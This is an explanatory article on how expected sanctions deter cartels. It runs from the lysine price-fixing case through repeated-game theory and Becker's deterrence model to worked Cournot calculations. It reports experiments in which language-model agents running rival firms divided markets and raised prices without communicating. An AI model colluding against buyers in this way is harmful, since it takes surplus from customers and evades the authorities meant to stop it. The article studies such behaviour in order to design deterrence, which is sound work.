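# When expected sanctions deter collusion among self-interested agents

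## Collusion, punishment and the idea of deterrence

Collusion is conduct by which rivals jointly earn more than they would by competing, at the expense of a third party such as buyers. Firms that sell the same product can collude by fixing a price, dividing up customers, or holding back output to raise the price. A group of firms that does this by agreement is a cartel. Competition law in the United States, the European Union and many other places forbids cartels. Because the authorities cannot watch every firm, they rely heavily on deterrence, which means punishing the cartels they do find severely enough to discourage others from forming. Most economic research on collusion is about firms run by people, but the same questions now arise for software agents that choose prices or quantities on a firm's behalf.

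### The lysine cartel

Lysine is an amino acid that farmers add to pig and chicken feed. One producer's lysine is as good as another's, so buyers choose almost entirely on price. *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson* (2000), a judgment by the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, describes in detail how lysine makers colluded. The case concerned two executives of Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American agricultural processor.

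Until the 1990s three companies made all the world's lysine: Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko of Japan, and Miwon (later Sewon) of South Korea. They fixed prices from time to time, at up to $3.00 a pound. Then another Korean company, Cheil Jedang, entered the market, and ADM opened the world's largest lysine plant in Illinois. A price war followed, and the price fell to about 70 cents.

In June 1992 the lysine producers ADM, Ajinomoto and Kyowa met in Mexico City, which they chose partly because it was outside American jurisdiction. They easily agreed on a price schedule but not on how much each company would sell. Two months later the cartel raised prices anyway, and lysine went from $0.70 to $1.05 a pound.

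The agreed price did not last, because any one company could win sales by quoting slightly less while the others kept to it. The others then had to match the lower bid or lose the customer. By the spring of 1993 the price was falling. A strong commodities market supported the price that summer, but the members still wanted a deal on volumes. In October Michael Andreas, ADM's vice chairman, threatened to flood the market unless Ajinomoto agreed to a volume deal that let ADM sell more than it had the year before.

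The producers worked out the details in Tokyo. Out of an expected 245,000 tons for 1994, Ajinomoto would sell 84,000, ADM 67,000 and the other three companies the rest, though Cheil did not agree until March 1994. Each company would report its monthly sales by telephone to Kanji Mimoto, an Ajinomoto manager. A company that sold more than its quota would buy lysine from those that had sold less, so undercutting no longer brought lasting extra sales. Mimoto testified that under this arrangement "lowering the price is very silly". The price stayed at the agreed level in early 1994, and each company finished the year fairly close to its quota.

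An outside investigation that began largely by accident ended the cartel. Mark Whitacre, who ran ADM's bioproducts division, was embezzling from the company and in 1992 invented a story about a Japanese saboteur to hide it. ADM's chief executive believed him and called the CIA, which passed the matter to the FBI. When an agent asked to tap his telephone, Whitacre confessed the hoax and, to save himself, agreed to inform on the price-fixing. He secretly taped his fellow conspirators for two and a half years, until the FBI raids in June 1995.

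In *Archer Daniels Midland Co. to Plead Guilty and Pay $100 Million*, the Department of Justice (1996) announced what was then the largest criminal antitrust fine. Of the $100 million, $70 million was for the lysine conspiracy and the rest was for a second conspiracy, in citric acid. A jury convicted Andreas, Whitacre and a third executive, Terrance Wilson, in 1998. The trial judge sentenced Andreas and Wilson to 24 months each, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions but sent the case back for longer sentences. In June 2000 the European Commission (2000) fined the five producers almost 110 million euros.

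### Why rivals compete once and may collude repeatedly

The price slide of 1993 has a simple explanation in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the example below, two firms each set either a high or a low price, and the profits are invented for illustration.

| | Firm B sets a high price | Firm B sets a low price |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A sets a high price** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 16 |
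| **Firm A sets a low price** | A earns 16, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Suppose first that the firms meet only once, in a one-round game. An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B sets a high price, A earns 16 by setting a low price and 10 by matching B. If B sets a low price, A earns 6 by matching B and 2 by setting a high price. A low price is therefore A's best response whatever B does, and the same holds for B because it faces the same payoffs.

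A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. In this game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both firms to set a low price. Both would prefer a payoff of 10 to 6, but neither can get it by acting alone, and a promise to keep the price high isn't credible if each firm profits from breaking it. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas.

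Three of these numbers matter throughout the theory of collusion. Competitive profit, π_N, is the 6 that each firm earns in the Nash equilibrium. Collusive profit, π_C, is 10. Deviation profit, π_D, is the 16 that a firm earns in the round when it breaks the arrangement and its rival keeps to it. The per-round collusive rent, Δπ, is the difference π_C − π_N, which here is 4.

The lysine producers met in the market month after month. In a repeated game, the same agents play the same round repeatedly and can react to what happened earlier. To compare profits at different dates, economists use a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's profit relative to this round's. With δ = 0.9, a profit of 10 counts as 9 now if it comes in the next round and 8.1 if it comes in the round after that. A patient firm has a δ near 1, while a firm that needs cash today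 or doubts that the market will exist next year has a lower one.

Suppose each firm sets a high price as long as the other does, and sets a low price forever after any price cut. A firm that cuts its price gains 6 at once (16 instead of 10) and then loses 4 in every later round (6 instead of 10). The discounted value of those losses is 4δ/(1 − δ). This is 36 at δ = 0.9, so the firm keeps its price high, but only 4 at δ = 0.5, so the firm cuts. The gain equals the discounted losses at δ = 0.6, so in this example any pair of firms at least that patient can sustain the high price.

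Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, gave the general form of the argument ("supergame" is an older word for a repeated game). If the players are patient enough, they can sustain in this way any outcome that gives each of them more than the one-round equilibrium does. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) identified Friedman as an early exception in a field that had mostly left discounting aside. The threat is credible because the price war is itself an equilibrium, so once it has begun, neither firm can do better by being the only one to stop, as the textbook chapter *Supergames* explains.

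Repetition makes collusion possible but does not guarantee it. Two firms that expect low prices forever are also in equilibrium, and the argument gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other. Collusion also requires that the firms not know which round is the last. If they do know, both will cut prices in that round, since no later round remains in which to punish anyone. They then have no future collusion to protect in the round before, so they cut prices there too, and so on back to the first round. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, another textbook chapter, applies this backward reasoning to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and finds no cooperation at all.

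A harder problem is that a price war also hurts the firms that wage it. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that players who can talk again after a breach may prefer to forgive it. If everyone foresees this, the threat of punishment deters less, and less collusion is sustainable in many games. The lysine producers bargained with difficult members more readily than they fought them. When Sewon demanded a larger share for 1995, the others excluded it from the volume agreement, Sewon promised to keep to the agreed price, and no price war followed.

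The lysine case was explicit collusion, because the members met, talked and agreed. But firms can follow the rule in the example (keep the price high until the other firm cuts) without talking, as long as each can see what the other has done and guess how it will react. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals reach a collusive outcome this way. Petrol retailers in Perth, Australia, came to raise prices in step with BP, and their margins began to grow in 2010. The difference matters to enforcers because a cartel that meets leaves witnesses and documents, while tacit collusion may leave only a record of prices, and its legal status is less clear.

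*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which simple learning programs arrived at prices above the competitive level without communicating. In one experiment, large language models running firms that sold several products divided the market among themselves, with no direct channel between them.

### Deterrence and the two kinds of punishment

The standard economic account of how punishment prevents offences comes from Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968), which analyses crime as economists analyse any other choice. A person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders may have the same basic motives as other people but stand to gain or lose different amounts by offending.

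Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the value that the offender puts on a given income. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive. Which of them does more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. If the offender prefers risk, a one per cent rise in the probability deters more than a one per cent rise in the punishment; if the offender dislikes risk, it is the other way round. For a risk-neutral offender, one who looks only at the average result, the two are interchangeable and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. A one-in-ten chance of losing 50 then deters exactly as well as an even chance of losing 10.

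Becker cites studies of seven felonies across American states, including robbery, burglary and car theft. They found fewer offences where convictions were more likely and where punishments were heavier, and the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect. These findings give some support to the general idea of deterrence, but they are correlational and concern street crime, so they are weak evidence for predictions about price-fixing firms. A firm with accountants and lawyers, though, seems if anything more likely than a car thief to weigh the chance and severity of punishment.

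Becker also applies the theory to collusion, where the offender, from the cartel's point of view, is the member that undercuts the agreed price or sells more than its share. The cartel has to find and punish such members, and both cost money. Finding them is usually harder when there are many sellers. Punishing them would be cheap if the cartel could levy fines and keep the proceeds, but a cartel that cannot use the courts has to resort to price wars or violence, which hurt the members that use them as well as the cheat.

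The word "punishment" therefore covers two things that have opposite effects on collusion. Colluding firms retaliate against a member that breaks the agreement. A low price triggers this retaliation, and the threat of it supports collusion. In the example above, the loss of 4 a round keeps each firm from cutting its price. An outside authority sanctions firms for colluding when it discovers the arrangement, and these sanctions discourage collusion by taking away part of what the high price earns. Whether heavier punishment makes a cartel more stable or less worth joining depends on who punishes whom, and for what.

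In practice, legal sanctions and a cartel's punishment of its own members interact. Becker notes that in Germany before the war, where cartels were legal, a cartel could often take a disloyal member to court. American law denies cartels that help, which weakens their retaliation even before anyone is fined. The lysine case suggests that monitoring members can also expose a cartel to legal sanctions. The producers needed meetings and monthly sales reports to check that everyone was keeping to the agreement, and the FBI recorded those meetings.

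The outside authority must then work out how large a sanction is needed to deter agents that care only about profit. Becker's offender obeys the law when breaking it brings no gain. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues apply the same assumption to AI agents. They ask whether an agent's surroundings make compliance more profitable than violation, and they do not rely on the agent's own values to produce compliance. In the example, each firm earns 4 more per round by colluding than by competing. An authority that detects collusion only some of the time must make the sanctions it does impose large enough to cancel that gain.

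## The deterrence inequality, term by term

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express the size of sanction needed in a single line, which they call a sufficient condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the per-round collusive rent, π_C − π_N. The term p is the probability that observable evidence leads to a sanction within a monitoring window, the run of rounds that the authority examines for signs of collusion. The sanction S is the present value of the total loss an agent can expect once sanctioned, including fines and profit forgone during any suspension from the market. The expected sanction is p times S.

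The inequality comes from comparing one round of collusion with one round of competition. A firm that colludes earns π_C and loses pS on average, while a firm that competes earns π_N. Collusion pays better only if

π_C − pS > π_N

or, after moving terms across, only if Δπ > pS. Once the expected sanction is at least as large as the rent, collusion has no advantage. In the price-setting example of the previous section the rent was 4, so an authority that sanctions colluding firms in one round out of ten needs a sanction of at least 40.

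With a sanction of exactly 40, a firm averages 6 a round whether it colludes or competes, so a firm that cares only about profit is indifferent and might as well collude. Strict deterrence therefore needs a strict inequality, pS > Δπ. *Penalties and the deterrence of unlawful collusion* (Harrington, 2014) states the same condition in terms of the fine, which must exceed the extra profit from colluding divided by the probability of detection. Any sanction above 40 is enough, but an authority can't count on a sanction of exactly 40 to deter collusion.

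The probability p also depends on whether the authority imposes a sanction after it discovers collusion. In the scheme that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested, the authority begins with a warning that carries no penalty. A case that ends with the warning adds nothing to pS, however quickly the authority opened it.

### The rent in a two-product market

To put numbers on the inequality one needs a market in which both competitive and collusive profits are known. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues took theirs from Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, who had pairs of language models run two competing firms for 50 rounds without telling them how many rounds there would be. It is a Cournot market, which means that the firms choose quantities and the total quantity then determines the price. Both firms can make two products, A and B. The price of each product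 is

price = 100 − Q/2

where Q is the number of units that the two firms together put on sale. In the version used here, Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and Firm 2 has the reverse costs. Each firm can make at most 100 units a round, a limit that doesn't affect any of the results below.

Take product A and suppose the firms compete. If Firm 1 makes q₁ units and Firm 2 makes q₂, Firm 1 earns (100 − (q₁ + q₂)/2 − 40) × q₁. Setting the derivative with respect to q₁ to zero gives its best response:

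q₁ = 60 − q₂/2

Firm 2 has the higher cost for this product, so its best response is lower, at q₂ = 50 − q₁/2. Both equations hold only when q₁ is 46.7 and q₂ is 26.7, which is the Nash equilibrium for product A. Product B has the same equilibrium with the firms swapped. Lin and colleagues found it numerically, by having the simulated firms respond to each other repeatedly until the quantities stopped changing.

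Now suppose the firms divide the market, and each makes only the product it can make more cheaply. Each firm then earns most by selling 60 units at a price of 70. No other arrangement gives the two firms a higher total profit, because the cheaper producer makes each product and sells it at the most profitable price.

| Per firm and round | Competition | Market division |
|---|---|---|
| Units of the product it makes cheaply | 46.7 | 60 |
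| Units of the other product | 26.7 | 0 |
| Price of each product | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit | 1,444 | 1,800 |

The per-round collusive rent is therefore about 356. A firm that leaves its costlier product to the rival loses 356 of profit on that product but earns 711 more on the one it keeps. Results from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues agree with the competitive figure. Without governance, their two firms together earned an average of 79,829 over a run, which they report as exceeding the competitive benchmark by 26.63 times that benchmark. This implies a benchmark of 2,889 per round, or 1,444 per firm.

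Language models can come close to the collusive figure. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, one firm run by the model GPT-4.1 wrote that it was now selling product B at $70 with a margin of $30, the same price and margin as in the table, and that its competitor had practically left that product. In another GPT-4.1 run, each product ended up with a single seller, and buyers' surplus (the value they get from the goods beyond what they pay) fell to about 73 per cent of its competitive level, compared with 67 per cent under complete market division at a price of $70.

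Dividing a market does not always produce a rent. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe earlier runs by Lin and colleagues, with older models, in which firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If two firms do this with opposite products, the price of each product falls to 57.5 and each firm earns about 1,438, slightly less than under competition. They have divided the market but produce too much to profit from it, so Δπ is negative and there is nothing to deter. An authority that looked only at market shares would still see two near-monopolies.

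To calculate Δπ from real data, an authority has to estimate what the firms would have earned without collusion. Boyer, Faye and colleagues (2019), in *Guiding Principles in Setting Cartel Sanctions*, warn that estimates go wrong when they assume perfect competition, where price equals cost, in a market that was never perfectly competitive. In the example, which has only two sellers, the price is 63.3 without collusion, and collusion raises it by 6.7, or about 11 per cent. An analyst who took the unit cost of 40 as the competitive price would attribute the whole markup of 30 to collusion and put the rent at 1,800, five times its true size.

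The rent also differs from the harm. Market division costs buyers 889 a round across the two products, while the firms together gain 711. The rest is lost because buyers go without units they would have bought at the lower price. Boyer and colleagues report that the economist William Landes favoured basing penalties on harm instead of gain. In this market, a harm-based penalty would be about a quarter larger than one that just cancels the firms' gain. The inequality uses the gain because a self-interested firm compares its own earnings under each option and has no reason to count buyers' losses.

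With Δπ at 356, a sanction S deters only if p is at least 356/S. The lowest fine rate in the scheme of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues is 35 per cent of a round's profit. For a fully colluding firm, that is a fine of 630, which deters only if p is at least 356/630, or about 0.56. A fine below 356 would not deter even if detection were certain. Δπ here is almost 20 per cent of collusive profit, so it is not surprising that *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that fines of a few per cent of profit generally had a minor effect in a price-setting market.

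When S includes a suspension, the size of S depends on the agent's patience as well as on the penalty. A firm that would otherwise compete loses 1,444 for every round it spends out of the market. If a five-round suspension begins in the next round, the loss has a present value of about 5,300 for a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 and about 1,400 for one with a discount factor of 0.5. Lin and colleagues point out that nobody clearly understands how language-model agents discount future payoffs. The same suspension may therefore deter one model and not another.

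### One round or a whole window

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use mismatched time periods in their inequality, measuring p over a monitoring window but Δπ over a single round. This makes no difference if the window is one round long, but a longer window can make collusion look unprofitable when it is very profitable.

Suppose the window is five rounds, p is 0.6 over those five rounds, and S is 630. The expected sanction is 378, which is more than the one-round rent of 356, so the inequality holds. But a firm that colludes for all five rounds gains five times the rent, 1,778, and loses an average of 378 in sanctions, leaving it 1,400 ahead. A sanction of 630 once every five rounds could not deter this firm even if the authority always caught it.

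The correction is to measure both sides over the same period. If the authority acts only at the end of a window of N rounds, the condition becomes

p_N × S ≥ N × Δπ

where p_N is the chance of a sanction over the whole window. For the five-round window this requires a sanction of about 2,963. That leaves out discounting, which makes the requirement stricter because the firm collects the rent before it pays the sanction. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a sanction in the fifth round, S has to be about 3,700.

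Alternatively, the authority may be able to act in any round, with the same chance p each time. The original form, pS ≥ Δπ, is then correct as long as p is the chance per round. A constant chance per round turns into a chance over N rounds as follows:

p_N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance of escaping detection in all N rounds. A 0.6 chance of being caught at least once in five rounds corresponds to a chance of about 0.167 per round, so the sanction needed is 356/0.167, or about 2,120.

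This is lower than 2,963 because the collusion can stop sooner. An authority that waits for the end of the window lets the firm collude for all five rounds. An authority that acts at once may end the collusion in the second or third round, and the firm loses the rent it would have collected afterwards. The firm then gets only about 3.6 rounds of collusion on average, so a smaller sanction is enough to deter it.

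The per-round form has another useful property, which is that it does not depend on how patient the firm is. Harrington assumes a constant chance of conviction in every period and supposes that a convicted cartel does not form again. Let V be what a firm gains by colluding until it is convicted, compared with competing throughout. In the first round it gains Δπ and loses pS on average. With probability 1 − p it escapes and faces the same prospect in the next round, which has a weight of δ. So

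V = Δπ − pS + (1 − p)δV

and solving for V gives

V = (Δπ − pS) / (1 − (1 − p)δ)

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of V depends only on whether the rent exceeds the expected sanction. The discount factor changes only the size of the firm's gain or loss. Boyer and colleagues give the same per-period condition for a model in which firms decide each period whether to continue a cartel.

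Mixing the periods can also lead to sanctions that are far too high. Boyer and colleagues call it a common mistake to divide a cartel's lifetime profit by the chance of detection in a single period. The table shows the sanction that seems sufficient in the Cournot example under each way of combining the numbers.

| Chance of a sanction | Rent | Sanction that seems to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 over five rounds | 356 for one round | 593 |
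| 0.167 per round | 356 for one round | 2,123 |
| 0.6 over five rounds | 1,778 for five rounds | 2,963 |
| 0.167 per round | 1,778 for five rounds | 10,617 |

Both 593 and 10,617 mix the periods. The lower figure is more dangerous for an authority that wants to deter collusion, because an agent facing it would keep colluding at a profit.

The same error is easy to make with real data. Harrington cites an estimate that American cartels have a 0.13 to 0.17 chance of being discovered and convicted each year, based only on cartels that were eventually convicted. Suppose that the rounds in the Cournot example are months and the yearly chance is 0.15. The monthly chance is then about 0.013, and the sanction has to be about 26,400. Mistakenly using the yearly chance with the monthly rent would give about 2,400.

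The number of rounds can be hard to establish. Boyer and colleagues describe a Canadian petrol cartel that the authorities charged with colluding from January 2004 to June 2006. Unusually steady prices across sellers suggested that it had begun in January 2001, and one of the accused admitted at trial that it had started early that year. The charge covered 30 of the cartel's about 66 months, so a sanction based on the charged period would have left out more than half of the gain.

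### What the inequality takes for granted

With the periods matched, the inequality still depends on several assumptions about the agents and the authority.

| Assumption | If it fails | Deterrence compared with the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are neutral towards risk | They dislike risk | Stronger |
| | They like risk | Weaker |
| Agents know p and S | They overestimate pS | Stronger |
| | They underestimate pS | Weaker |
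| Agents can pay the sanction | They have too few assets | Weaker |
| Only colluding agents face sanctions | Some competing agents face them too | Weaker |
| The authority carries out the sanction | It sometimes backs down | Weaker |

Most of these failures leave an authority with less deterrence than it calculated. A firm with assets of 500 loses at most 500, whatever the official fine. If firms that compete instead of colluding are also sanctioned, with probability q, then colluding raises the risk by only p − q, and the condition becomes (p − q)S ≥ Δπ. If the authority backs down in half the cases it detects, the probability of a sanction is half the probability of detection. An authority that sets S at exactly Δπ/p has no margin for these shortfalls.

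Agents decide before they know the outcome, so their beliefs about p and S matter more than the true values. The sample notices from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment mention fines and suspension but give no probability of detection, so an agent would have to estimate it from experience. An agent that has colluded for several rounds without a penalty may underestimate p.

An agent that is unsure about both p and S also shouldn't estimate each one separately and multiply the averages. Suppose the authority is equally likely to be lax, with p at 0.2 and S at 200, or strict, with p at 0.8 and S at 1,000. Multiplying the average p of 0.5 by the average S of 600 gives an expected sanction of 300, which is less than the rent of 356. But the true expected sanction is 420, the average of 40 in the lax case and 800 in the strict case. The agent should therefore compete, though it would collude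 if it multiplied the averages.

### Attitudes to risk

Collusion under the threat of a sanction is a gamble, and the inequality uses only its average payoff. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which measures the risk attitudes of AI models, describes these attitudes in the standard way, using the certainty equivalent. This is the certain payoff that an agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. It equals the gamble's average payoff for a risk-neutral agent, and is lower for a risk-averse agent and higher for a risk-seeking one. A sanction deters an agent whose certainty equivalent for colluding is no higher than the competitive profit.

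The calculation uses a utility function, the U in Becker's formula. As *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) explains, a concave function, one that gets flatter as income rises, produces risk-averse choices, and a convex one, which gets steeper, produces risk-taking. A firm that colludes ends the round with π_C − S if it has to pay the sanction and π_C if it does not. It has no reason to collude if

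p × U(π_C − S) + (1 − p) × U(π_C) ≤ U(π_N)

Solving for p gives

p ≥ (U(π_C) − U(π_N)) / (U(π_C) − U(π_C − S))

If utility equals income, this is the original inequality, p ≥ Δπ/S. The table compares that case with a concave utility function, the logarithm of the round's income, and a convex one, the square of that income. All figures are for the Cournot example.

| Firm | Smallest p when S = 630 | Expected sanction | Smallest p when S = 1,700 | Expected sanction |
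|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (logarithm) | 0.51 | 322 | 0.08 | 129 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.56 | 356 | 0.21 | 356 |
| Risk-seeking (square) | 0.62 | 388 | 0.36 | 607 |

With a fine of 630, the three firms need similar chances of detection to be deterred. With a fine of 1,700, which leaves a colluding firm only 100 for the round, the risk-seeking firm needs a chance of detection more than four times as high as the risk-averse firm does. The heavier and rarer the sanction, the more deterrence depends on a firm's attitude to risk, which the authority may not know.

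A firm's wealth matters too, and the calculation treats a single round's income as all of it. If the risk-averse firm also has 100,000 in the bank and its utility is the logarithm of its total wealth, the p needed to deter it with a fine of 630 is just under 0.564, practically the same as for the risk-neutral firm. The plain inequality is therefore a good approximation for a large firm facing modest fines, but a poor one when the sanction could ruin the firm.

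Risk attitude also affects whether an authority should rely on frequent detection or heavy sanctions. For a risk-neutral offender, only the product pS matters. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy would then be to make p very small and S very large, since investigators cost money and fines mostly move money from one party to another. Risk aversion can weaken this case, even though it allows a smaller expected sanction to deter. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), in its entry *law, public enforcement of*, explains that when a heavier fine and a lower probability keep deterrence the same, a risk-averse offender pays less on average because the extra risk is itself a burden. The authority therefore collects less in fines, and this loss can exceed what it saves on enforcement.

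If offenders like risk, rare and heavy sanctions deter them poorly. In the crime studies Becker cited, conviction rates had a stronger effect than the severity of punishment, which he took as a sign that many offenders do like risk.

The inference depends on whether a convicted offender keeps the gain from the offence. In Becker's formula, the offender keeps it and pays the fine out of it. According to a survey of the economics of crime on FindLaw, Brown and Reynolds showed in 1973 that Becker's conclusion does not follow if a convicted offender goes without the gain and also pays the fine. *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences* likewise finds that the conclusion fails when the authorities can confiscate illegal gains and some attempts at crime are unsuccessful.

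The Cournot example shows why confiscation matters. Suppose the total sanction of 630 consists of 356 in confiscated rent and a fine of 274. Raising the probability of detection by one per cent raises the expected loss on the whole 630 by one per cent, while raising the fine by one per cent affects only the 274. A risk-neutral firm therefore responds more than twice as strongly to the probability as to the fine, and an observer using Becker's formula would conclude that it likes risk. So the studies of street crime, though compatible with a taste for risk, do not establish one.

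Researchers can measure an AI agent's risk attitude directly. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* does this by offering models a choice between a risky payoff and a certain one and finding the certain payoff at which they are indifferent. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* cautions that researchers must check that a utility function predicts a model's choices before using it to infer the model's risk attitude. If no utility function fits an agent well, thresholds like those in the table above do not apply to it.

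An authority that doesn't know how its agents regard risk can make their attitudes matter less by detecting collusion more often and punishing it less heavily. With a fine of 1,700, the smallest detection probability p that deters collusion varies from 0.08 to 0.36 across the three firms. With a fine of 630, it varies only from 0.51 to 0.62. If detection were certain, all three would stop colluding at the same fine, 356, because the outcome would no longer be uncertain. The authority would, however, have to pay for much closer monitoring.

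## Why collusion can break while it still pays

An expected sanction pS of at least Δπ removes the reason to collude, but collusion can fail at a lower expected sanction, as it did when the lysine producers undercut each other in 1993. To last, collusion must pay more than competition after subtracting expected sanctions (the profitability condition), and it must leave no member able to gain by breaking the arrangement (the stability condition). An authority can deter collusion by making either condition fail, so pS ≥ Δπ is sufficient but not necessary.

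In *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, a survey of research on cartel members who report themselves, Spagnolo argues that authorities can make a cartel unstable much more easily than they can make it unprofitable. A cartel cannot take a cheating member to court, so it depends on each member's fear of retaliation. The difference in difficulty depends on how patient the firms are and how much one of them can gain by cheating.

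### The stability condition

In the Cournot example, the two firms have divided the market. Each sells 60 units of the product it makes more cheaply and earns 1,800 a round, against 1,444 under competition. Suppose Firm 1 keeps selling 60 units of A but also starts selling B, Firm 2's product. Firm 1's best response in B is 50 minus half its rival's quantity, which gives 20 units. The price of B falls from 70 to 60, and Firm 1 makes 10 on each of its 20 units. Its deviation profit, π_D, is therefore 2,000, while Firm 2's profit drops to 1,200.

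Suppose that a breach ends the collusion for good, so that both firms compete from the next round on. Suppose also that the authority can still sanction Firm 1 in the round of the breach, with the usual probability p, and that a cartel which pays a sanction carries on colluding afterwards. A firm that always keeps to the arrangement then expects a total of

(π_C − pS) / (1 − δ)

and a firm that breaches now expects

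π_D − pS + δπ_N / (1 − δ)

Collusion is stable if keeping to it is worth at least as much as breaching. Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ turns this into

π_C − pS ≥ (1 − δ)(π_D − pS) + δπ_N

and collecting the terms in pS gives the stability condition:

pS ≤ Δπ − ((1 − δ)/δ)(π_D − π_C)

The limit on the right is the rent minus an allowance for the temptation to breach. In the example, that temptation is 200 (2,000 − 1,800). For patient firms with a discount factor of 0.9, the allowance is 22 and collusion breaks once pS exceeds 333. For impatient firms with a discount factor of 0.5, the allowance is the full 200 and collusion breaks once pS exceeds 156. In both cases, collusion is profitable until pS reaches 356. With a sanction of 630, an authority therefore needs a detection probability of 0.56 to make collusion unprofitable, but only about 0.53 to make it unstable between the patient firms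 and 0.25 between the impatient ones.

When pS lies between 156 and 356, the impatient firms would both earn more by colluding, even after paying the sanctions, but neither can trust the other to keep to the arrangement.

Without sanctions, the condition reduces to the standard test that *Cartel Stability under Quality Differentiation* (Bos and Marini, 2018) applies to cartels: π_C must be at least (1 − δ)π_D + δπ_N. In the example, market division passes this test if δ is at least 0.36, so less patient firms don't need to be deterred. As δ approaches 1, the allowance shrinks to zero and the stability limit rises to 356. The value of δ depends partly on how fast rivals react, because a firm gives less weight to retaliation it expects next year than to retaliation it expects tomorrow. Where software reprices daily, the gap between the two conditions may be so small that an authority has to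 aim for pS ≥ Δπ anyway.

Members of the same cartel can also differ. Bos and Marini study firms that sell better and worse versions of a product and keep their old market shares when they collude. In their model, the lowest discount factor at which a firm keeps to the arrangement is

(r/4) / (r/4 + m)

where r is the amount by which the cartel raises prices and m is the firm's profit margin under competition. If the cartel raises prices by 4, a firm with a competitive margin of 4 keeps to the arrangement at any discount factor of at least 0.2, but a firm with a margin of 1 needs 0.5. The firm with the thin margin sells less, so it has less to lose if competition returns. A cartel that covers the whole industry needs every member to meet the stability condition, which means that the authority only has to tip the weakest.

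### When detection ends the cartel

The calculation so far lets the cartel carry on after it pays a sanction. The lysine cartel did not survive the FBI raids. If detection ends collusion for good, a colluding firm reaches the next round of collusion only with probability 1 − p. It therefore gives future collusive profit a weight of (1 − p)δ instead of δ, and the stability condition becomes

pS ≤ Δπ − ((1 − β)/β)(π_D − π_C), where β = (1 − p)δ

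The profitability limit stays at 356 because its calculation already assumed that a convicted cartel does not form again. The cartel becomes less stable because a firm that expects it to end soon has less to lose by breaching today. The table shows the sanction needed in the Cournot example when δ is 0.9.

| Chance of detection per round | Sanction that makes collusion unprofitable | Sanction that breaks a cartel that resumes after detection | Sanction that breaks a cartel that detection ends |
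|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,556 | 3,333 | 3,086 |
| 0.3 | 1,185 | 1,111 | 794 |
| 0.5 | 711 | 667 | 222 |
| 0.6 | 593 | 556 | 0 |

Once p exceeds 0.6, market division fails even without a fine. With δ at 0.5, that threshold falls to 0.28. An authority with a good chance of catching cartels could then deter them just by ordering them to stop, as long as the firms compete afterwards. If the firms expect to resume colluding after a pause, the sanction needed rises back towards the higher figures.

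### What it means for compliance to be a best response

Competing is already a best response to a rival that competes, with or without a sanction. Taken literally, then, the requirement that a sanction be large enough to make compliance a best response sets no target for its size.

However, patient firms also have a collusive equilibrium, which the sanction is meant to remove. An authority succeeds in this sense if its p and S leave no collusive equilibrium that the firms would prefer to competition.

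Preventing every collusive arrangement is a stronger requirement than breaking a particular one. The figures of 333 and 156 apply to complete market division, and firms that cannot sustain it may turn to a milder arrangement. If each firm sells about 62 units of its own product and 2 of its rival's, collusive profit falls to about 1,770, but the temptation to breach falls too. With δ at 0.5, this arrangement holds until pS reaches about 179. For the patient firms, milder arrangements make almost no difference. No milder arrangement earns a rent above 356, so a sanction that meets pS ≥ Δπ for complete market division also makes the milder ones unprofitable, provided that they carry the same expected sanction.

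A sanction below the stability limit leaves both equilibria in place, but it can still make collusion riskier. Suppose δ is 0.9 and each firm must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep to the arrangement or enter the rival's product market. If either firm enters, both compete from then on. If both enter, each earns 1,400 in that round. Without sanctions, a firm does better to keep to the arrangement if it believes its rival is at least 6 per cent likely to do the same. An expected sanction of 250 in each round of collusion, including a round in which a firm breaches, raises that threshold to 21 per cent.

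### Retaliation as a penal code

The limits in the example also depend on how firms punish each other. So far they have punished a breach by competing forever, but harsher punishments are possible. The economist Dilip Abreu gave the general theory in 1988, and *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) applies it to pricing software. Abreu's simple penal code for two firms consists of a plan for colluding and a separate punishment plan for each firm. The firms follow the collusive plan until one firm alone departs from it, and then switch to that firm's punishment. A firm that departs from either punishment plan starts its own punishment from the beginning. The code is an equilibrium if, at every point in every plan, neither firm would gain more by departing for one round than it would lose from the punishment that follows.

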